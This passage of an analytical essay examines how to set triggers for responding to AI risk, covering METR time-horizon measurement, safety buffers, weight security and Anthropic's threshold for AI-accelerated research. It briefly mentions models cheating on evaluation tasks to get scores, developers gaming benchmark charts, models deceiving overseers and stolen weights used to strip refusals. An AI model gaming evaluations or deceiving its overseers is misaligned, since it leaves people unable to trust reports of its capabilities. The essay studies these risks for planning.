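| 6 months | 1/2.4 of D | 1/5.7 of D |
| 12 months | 1/4.4 of D | 1/18 of D |
| 24 months | 1/14 of D | 1/180 of D |
| 48 months | 1/160 of D | 1/18,000 of D |

Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. An organization that needs a year to respond should act when AI can do tasks of about 36 hours at the slower rate, or 9 hours at the faster one. An organization that needs four years should have acted when AI could do tasks of about an hour at the slower rate, or about 30 seconds at the faster one. AI passed both levels long ago, so that organization should start now because it has no trigger left to wait for.

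Slower tests require a lower trigger. For the laboratory trial with novices, m was about eight months. If the response takes a year, an m that long lowers the trigger from 1/4.4 of D to about 1/7 at the slower rate, and from 1/18 to about 1/47 at the faster one.

These figures are less precise than they look, because nobody knows D. If the real danger level is a quarter of what planners assumed, AI reaches it two doublings sooner. At 7 months per doubling, that is 14 months, more than the year set aside for the response. The rule also works only with a measure that can keep doubling, not with a test score that stops at 100 percent.

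The simple rule also assumes a constant rate of growth. Suppose three successive doublings take 7, 5 and 3 months. Capability then grows eightfold in 15 months, compared with a factor of 4.4 if it doubled every 7 months, so a trigger that gives 15 months of warning has to sit at an eighth of D. Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every 18 months, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. A commenter on Ngo's post expected growth to start slowly and then speed up, because AI that could handle half-hour tasks would already be doing much of the work of AI research. People who expect AI to speed up its own progress in this way need to set their triggers lower than the simple rule suggests.

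### Safety buffers

Developers have tried to get the same protection by testing for a warning level below the dangerous one, with the gap between them as a safety buffer. In the first version of its safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised tests that would detect warning signs before a model needed stronger safeguards. It also promised to pause training if the model's capabilities were about to exceed what the existing security measures could handle. The company set the buffer at sixfold scaling, which roughly meant that developers could scale up a model at the warning level by a factor of six before it became dangerous.

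A year later Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give "confident buffer predictions," so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. The dispute over emergence matters because a sixfold margin in scale would not protect against a dangerous ability that appears after a twofold increase.

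Even if scale predicted capability perfectly, a fixed multiple would leave less time as progress sped up. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, which would take 18 months if scale doubles every 7 months but about 9 if it doubles every 3.6. It would be safer to decide how many months the response will take, calculate the multiple from that, and recalculate it whenever the growth rate changes.

A wider buffer also means more false alarms. A trigger at 1/18 of D fires more than a year before any danger, when the models may look harmless. If progress then stalls, people will have changed their strategy unnecessarily, and they may take the next trigger less seriously.

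### Securing model weights

Protecting a model's weights from theft is a good example of a slow response. Someone who steals the weights can train away the model's refusals and avoid the filters on the developer's own product. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) explains how developers have tied stronger security to capability thresholds. Many developers use a scale from the research organization RAND, on which level 3 should keep out criminal hackers and other non-state groups. Higher levels are meant to resist governments, but experts disagree about whether a company can do that, or for how long.

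The work is especially hard for small companies. Painter says fewer than 30 people can be enough to reach the frontier of AI research. Someone at one company told him that meeting the security requirements might mean stopping research and moving the whole team onto security.

In September 2023, Anthropic was already preparing what it called ASL-3 safeguards, which included security against non-state thieves, and expected them to need "substantial effort, investment, and planning." It activated them 20 months later, in May 2025. That month it also amended the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a change it described as minor. The 20 months are only a rough guide to R, since the company may not have worked at full speed throughout. If the response takes 20 months and detection takes three, the trigger should come at about 1/10 of D under the rule at the slower growth rate,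 and at 1/84 of D at the faster one.

Security also has an earlier deadline than filters. A developer can add filters any time before release, but thieves can take the weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic's 2023 framework therefore required the security to be in place before the company trained a model of the relevant level, so the lead time has to include the months spent on training.

Nobody can give a value of R for the strongest protection. In its 2026 framework revision, Anthropic quoted RAND's view that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Developers can't time a trigger for work of unknown length, so the sensible course is to start the research now and save triggers for steps they know how to do, such as moving a team to a more secure facility.

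### The case for a crude line

Since D is unknown and the growth rate keeps changing, any trigger will be somewhat arbitrary. It may still be worth having, because people can prepare for a line they have agreed on in advance. Grace observes that people built fire alarms and decided beforehand what everyone should do when one went off. She suggests that someone reluctant to seem frightened can say early on that they will leave if the alarm rings, and then have a reason to go that doesn't depend on how brave or scared they look at the time. Similarly, someone writing a cautious policy years ahead is under less pressure to seem calm. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought practice was the important part, since children learn to respond to fire alarms through drills. People could perhaps train themselves to respond to a "semi-arbitrary" advance in AI in the same way.

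Painter has seen a more practical benefit inside companies. Managers tend to regard the teams that build new models as the core of the business, and security as useful but separate. Once a company has written down that a certain capability requires a certain level of security, its managers can see that poor security might delay a new model. In his experience, companies then hire for security and spend on it earlier than they otherwise would. This happens before anyone reaches the threshold, so the benefit doesn't depend much on whether the threshold was exactly right.

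A crude threshold can still fail when a model gets close to it. Test results may be too ambiguous to show whether the model has crossed it, as Anthropic found, and a developer facing an expensive response may move it. Critics can always correctly object that the number was arbitrary.

Anthropic has had more success with a threshold that is easy to check and easy to act on. By early 2026 it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. It had already committed to writing a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. There is no theoretical reason to think danger begins at Opus 4.5, but the company could compare new models with it fairly easily. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that February, even though it had concluded that the model was below the research threshold. Writing a report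 is much less burdensome than pausing, so this is only weak evidence that a developer would pause at an equally arbitrary threshold.

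## Is the length of tasks AI agents can finish a good trigger?

Counting back from a danger level requires a measure that can keep doubling, and the best known is METR's time horizon for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The model usually works several times faster, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run unattended.

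### How METR measures a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's human time.
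3. It gives a model the same tasks and runs it six times on each. Reviewers check for runs in which the model got its score by cheating.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of human time, then reads off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50 and 80 percent.

The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off with each doubling of task length. When p is 50 percent, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

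For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points determine the whole curve, with β at about 0.56. GPT-5 should succeed on roughly two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour ones, and its horizon at 99 percent would be about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, partly because it would need a great many very short tasks to measure them.

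A model with a 50 percent success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Trying again is therefore unlikely to help with a task in the failing group.

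### From fifty minutes to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

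METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It takes both figures from The Information.

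The new pace fits the older result. Going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in the 20 months between the two reports takes about 5.6 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. This is only a rough check, because the tasks changed in between. Still, the change of pace matters for planning, because someone who chose a 40-hour trigger in March 2025 and trusted the seven-month trend would have expected it to fire in mid-2028.

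The fast trend applies to work that a program can check. For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

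Models improved somewhat on the design task. A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar." Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar," though METR still couldn't use its output. There are too few judgment tasks to tell how fast models are improving at them.

One likely reason for the gap is that much of the progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works well when a program can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. It is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

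### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast for 2026 on January 14. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra thought progress might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She gave an 80 percent chance of a horizon above 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of one above 40.

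By March 5, Cotra had given up on this forecast (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

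November's figure of about a working week is well above her January median and well below her March guess. The year isn't over and the tasks are different, so we can't yet tell which forecast was better. But a specialist changed her year-end estimate by a factor of four in seven weeks, mainly because of one model. An organization that schedules its response around such a forecast has to be ready to redo the schedule several times a year.

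### Had AI passed 24 hours?

Suppose a foundation had chosen a task length of 24 hours as its trigger. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could have said whether AI had reached that length. The top of the interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

The foundation could have decided in advance how to treat the uncertainty, but the choice greatly affects when it would act. If later intervals kept the same proportions, the top of the interval would reach 24 hours when the best estimate was 4.4 hours, and the bottom would reach 24 hours when the best estimate was 54 hours. Those two dates are thirteen months apart, which is longer than many responses would take. An organization that can tolerate a false alarm but not a miss should use the top of the interval.

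Adding tasks narrows the interval. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper bound for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are all double the true times, the horizons of the best models will be nearly double their true values too, and extra runs will not reveal the error.

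Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR has typically used about four attempts per task, which would take about 640 hours for a month-long task. Most of the human times in the November set are estimates too.

Analysis choices matter less than this, but they matter more as models come to solve nearly all the tasks in the set. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical mistake whose correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress.

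The trigger also depended on METR having tasks hard enough to measure the leading models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Until its November update, six months later, METR had no reliable way to show that a model had passed a 24-hour threshold. By then, the leading models had reached about 40 hours. The foundation would have learned that AI had passed the threshold at some point since February, but would have had no good way to tell when.

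So a time horizon is clearly defined, but its measured value is uncertain. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It calls the method useful and robust as a description, but notes that the resulting horizons depend on whose times set the human baseline and on the mix of problems. Besides a number of hours, a usable trigger would have to name the set of tasks, the success rate and which part of the confidence interval counts.

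### Ten times longer isn't always ten times harder

In METR's curve, every doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 of METR's tasks. They replaced the straight line in the formula, which relates difficulty for AI to human time, with a flexible curve fitted to the data. The new curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes.

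The same proportional increase in time horizon therefore reflects a different gain in ability depending on where it starts. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out of the fitting.

This doesn't undermine the overall trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. When they calculated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the results matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The old and new methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models. The biggest changes are for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4.

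Extrapolating beyond the existing tasks, which stop at about 30 hours, is a bigger worry for someone setting a trigger. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle for longer tasks to stay on the same straight line. If difficulty is flat between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement in ability would let AI finish tasks across that whole range, and a planner who had counted on it taking more than two doublings would have eight months less than expected. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall while models kept improving.

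Human time may also be the wrong scale for some kinds of work. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* says that factoring a huge number and persuading a head of state to end a war are difficult in such different ways that it makes little sense to compare them in hours. *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time alone probably doesn't explain difficulty well enough, and suggests tracking several features of a task, including the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it. Cost would be easier to measure for long projects, but the same work costs less as AI gets cheaper, so a trigger set in dollars would shift even if the work were just as difficult.

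### Projects that a team can divide

Cotra has a different doubt about very long horizons, which is that few projects are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a bug is an hour-long task. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work on a simple game is a little easier to divide, though the parts keep interfering with one another. A month's work usually benefits from a written design and separate pieces, and companies nearly always divide projects that would take one person years.

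METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could hand them out to a thousand people. Cotra argues that much ordinary long work may be only somewhat harder to divide. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning tasks and keeping records while others did the work.

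Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People rely on a shared, unwritten sense of a project's purpose, and dividing a six-month project into tasks precise enough to do without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and can keep doing tedious work, so they could do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate. Agents had already written a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take one person weeks or months. On tasks like those, she thought their time horizon was already above 100 hours in March.

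On Ngo's scale, AI can do nearly everything once it can do year-long tasks. If Cotra's argument is right, that point would come sooner. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 25 times as long as an 80-hour task. At 3.6 months per doubling, a planner who expects danger at year-long tasks would count on having almost 17 months after AI can do 80-hour tasks. If teams of agents can divide the work, the planner may not have that time. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large human team, which would exclude difficulty that extra workers can overcome.

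### Which danger does a long horizon warn of?

METR's tasks come mostly from AI developers' work, so the time horizon is most relevant to the automation of AI research. It is also relevant to cyberattacks, since some of the tasks are in cybersecurity. It has little to do with whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, which depends on knowledge and laboratory skill. It also doesn't measure whether a model is inclined to deceive its overseers.

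Even for AI research, the length of tasks agents can finish is an incomplete guide to how well they would do real work. METR says its human times should be compared with those of someone new to a project, such as a newly hired freelancer. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. Real jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

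Developers have begun to publish data on this gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80 percent success rate, he estimated a real-world horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

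Naam is an author and investor doing his own analysis, and he estimated the METR side of the comparison from a separate index of benchmark scores. One objection to his analysis is that employees may sometimes give models impossible tasks, which would make the internal horizons look too short. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and only a large error would remove most of that.

A trigger can still work despite this kind of gap. If real work followed the same trend as tidy tasks, but five doublings behind, the tidy tasks would give 18 months of extra warning. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation from METR's chart. A planner can't convert a growing gap into a fixed number of months of warning.

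Waiting until models do well on judgment and messy work could be too late. METR's study inside Anthropic, also from November, suggested that AI might already be doubling the company's pace of progress, even though models were still failing METR's judgment tasks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for acceleration. AI can apparently speed up research a great deal by taking over the engineering while people still choose what to study.

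### Inflated scores and missing models

METR keeps most of its tasks private and has people review suspicious runs, which makes its results harder to manipulate than a developer's own, but it has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, observed that only 14 tasks fell in the range that then separated the best models. Solving one or two more would raise a model's time horizon considerably, and a developer could do this by training on similar problems without improving the model's general capabilities. The post also argued that the shape of the curve almost guarantees that a model that solves one more task will land on the exponential trend. So a new point on the trend line is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

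Anyone can look up the horizons METR publishes, which isn't true of most measures of what happens inside a developer. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, much less than the months laboratory trials take. But METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. When it last updated its chart in May, it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also publishes a horizon only once a model is public, so a developer could be using a much stronger model internally that isn't on the chart.

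### Deciding what to do at a given horizon

The length of tasks AI agents can finish is most directly useful as a trigger for research groups that, like ARIA, might leave some of their planned work to frontier models. Such a group could list the engineering jobs in its plan, estimate how long each would take a capable freelancer, and set its trigger at the task length that covers most of them. The number of hours isn't in itself a reason to act, since a 40-hour horizon isn't enough for a ministry to decide which law to pass or for a security team to decide which attackers to prepare for.

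The group should use the 80 percent horizon, since checking and repairing failed work also takes time. If GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons still holds, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 percent horizon of about seven hours. The internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that even seven hours could be far too high an estimate for a group's everyday work. When METR's figure reaches the trigger, the group can give an agent a few jobs that its staff have already finished and compare the results before changing its plan.

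## Is AI speeding up AI research a good trigger?

Faster AI research is probably the milestone most closely connected to the risk, because it would leave people less time to prepare for every other danger. Models that can coach an amateur through building a weapon, break into well-defended networks or deceive their overseers would all arrive sooner. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI agents do the research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing models on AI research before other sensitive fields, such as energy or robotics, and adds that AI research is easier to assess.

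AI research acceleration, the factor by which the use of AI speeds up progress in AI capabilities, also affects the timing of every other trigger. If people set a trigger by working backward from a danger and assumed the old pace of progress, the trigger will come too late once progress speeds up.

### Double the rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, the company considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration," which has two conditions:

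1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities. It compares this with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has observed, in each case without significant AI contributions to AI research. An extended rate is one that lasted at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from other factors such as more staff or computing power. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

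Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of the models grows 9-fold. Two such years would multiply it by 9 twice, so doubling the rate means growing about 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If training compute still only triples in a year, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27 in that year, which normally takes three years. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, and overall progress by only about 1.2.

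In April, Anthropic revised how it applies the threshold, in version 3.1 of its policy, to better reflect its intent. The policy now states that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. Without that distinction, readers could easily have concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. A comment quoted in *wunan's shortform* cites a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, in which Anthropic gave heavy users' own estimates of how much AI helped them. The median estimate was a factor of two, and the mean was over three.

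The July revision also settled whether AI meets the threshold when it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old level. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the same balance could continue. That definition suits a planner estimating how much time is left better than one estimating how much work AI can take over. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize," and it changed the definition twice between April and July.

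Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to delaying development only in limited circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model but can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. Otherwise it plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems. If it removes important information from a public risk report, it must let an outside reviewer read the full version and publish a commentary.

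### Asking the staff

Anthropic once had a milestone that sounded easier to check, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. This was the lower of two thresholds it created in March 2025 by splitting its research threshold. The company judged its models' research abilities partly by surveying its own staff.

METR criticized this in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including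 its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

METR had good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on a random selection of their tasks. They took 19 percent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes newer data on how AI speeds up developers. By then the tools had improved, and some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without them, which probably excluded some of the tasks where AI helped most. The slowdown is surely out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

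Companies can count output instead, but output is also a flawed measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggested a strict reading of a reported fourfold productivity gain. Under this reading, Anthropic would find its AI just as valuable as having its technical staff work four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered a gain of that kind very unlikely.

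### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's next study relied much less on how fast people felt. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. METR published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

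The data included scores for models that Anthropic had never released. METR could date these by the day most employees got access, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains, and so put them on the same timeline as public models. This changed the picture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the usual rate of progress on either side. He thinks the internal models rule that story out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

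METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

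The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the ceiling on many of its benchmarks, and nobody knows how well gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended work.

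When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own trend may be the better guide. Brinsa mentions that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow. This matters because the policy requires a doubling of the fastest extended rate without much help from AI, while METR's estimate of 1.9 is relative to a particular 19-month period.

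METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

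Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR disclosed that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down. It said a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

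Lorica (2026) lists most of these limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, but the finding is much better evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased than for any specific estimate of how much.

### Less than two or roughly two?

On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about what Anthropic had told the public in August. Anthropic had said that AI was making its work much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests were saturating.

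The private version of the August report was more hesitant, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

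The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent. Nobody can measure acceleration anywhere near that precisely, so Anthropic's statement was defensible as a best guess. It was still misleading, because readers of the public version couldn't tell how close to 2 the company thought it was. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

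Anthropic declared on November 10 that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows this. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

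If Anthropic had already crossed the line by July 15, an organization that waited for the declaration lost almost four months. At double the usual pace, that is nearly eight months of normal progress.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

Cotra argues that doubled progress means AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by a much larger factor, perhaps ten. Her argument has three steps:

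1. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must account for the entire acceleration, so algorithmic progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. If the supply of computing power for experiments grows only as fast as before, labor has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
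3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that the labor speedup may need to be about 10 times.

Cotra compares the speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from each researcher now having the output of a ten-person team, since ten people get in each other's way. She says the figure is very uncertain and could be substantially higher or lower.

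The first two steps can be repeated with other numbers. Suppose that training compute and algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's 9-fold example. If overall progress speeds up by a factor of s, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of 2s − 1. The required labor speedup is (2s − 1)² if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only 2s − 1 if experiment compute rises above that trend by the same factor as labor.

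| Overall speedup | Algorithmic speedup | Labor speedup, experiment compute on its old trend | Labor speedup, experiment compute rising equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

METR said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it, and the labor speedup in the third column rises from 2.6 to 25 between those two values. Squaring magnifies any uncertainty in the measurement. The estimate is also no more reliable than the benchmark trend it is based on. The lower figure for all developers would imply that researchers are working about three times as fast rather than ten times.

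The relative weight of labor and experiments matters less, at least for modest changes. Greenblatt has used a model that weights labor at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. Those weights would lower the 9 in the table to about 7.4, while a labor weight of only 0.4 would raise it to nearly 16. So people who think a shortage of compute limits research should conclude that AI has sped up labor more, if they accept that progress has doubled and that experiment compute didn't contribute.

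Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that last assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses compute to test ideas. If AI made its researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. In a rough version of the calculation using Greenblatt's weights, labor contributes 55 percent of a joint increase in labor and compute, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

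Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure holds only if the company acted on them. If it did, researchers would need to be only about three times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic could still have been right to declare the threshold met, since its policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. But the cause matters for what happens next, because Anthropic can't keep increasing its computing power as quickly as it can copy software, and a government can restrict computing power. Tadepalli considers his result an argument for regulating the computing power used in research.

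Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten but adds little support for it. The answers came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. The result of the 2025 trial is another reason to give them little weight.

### The research AI can't do yet

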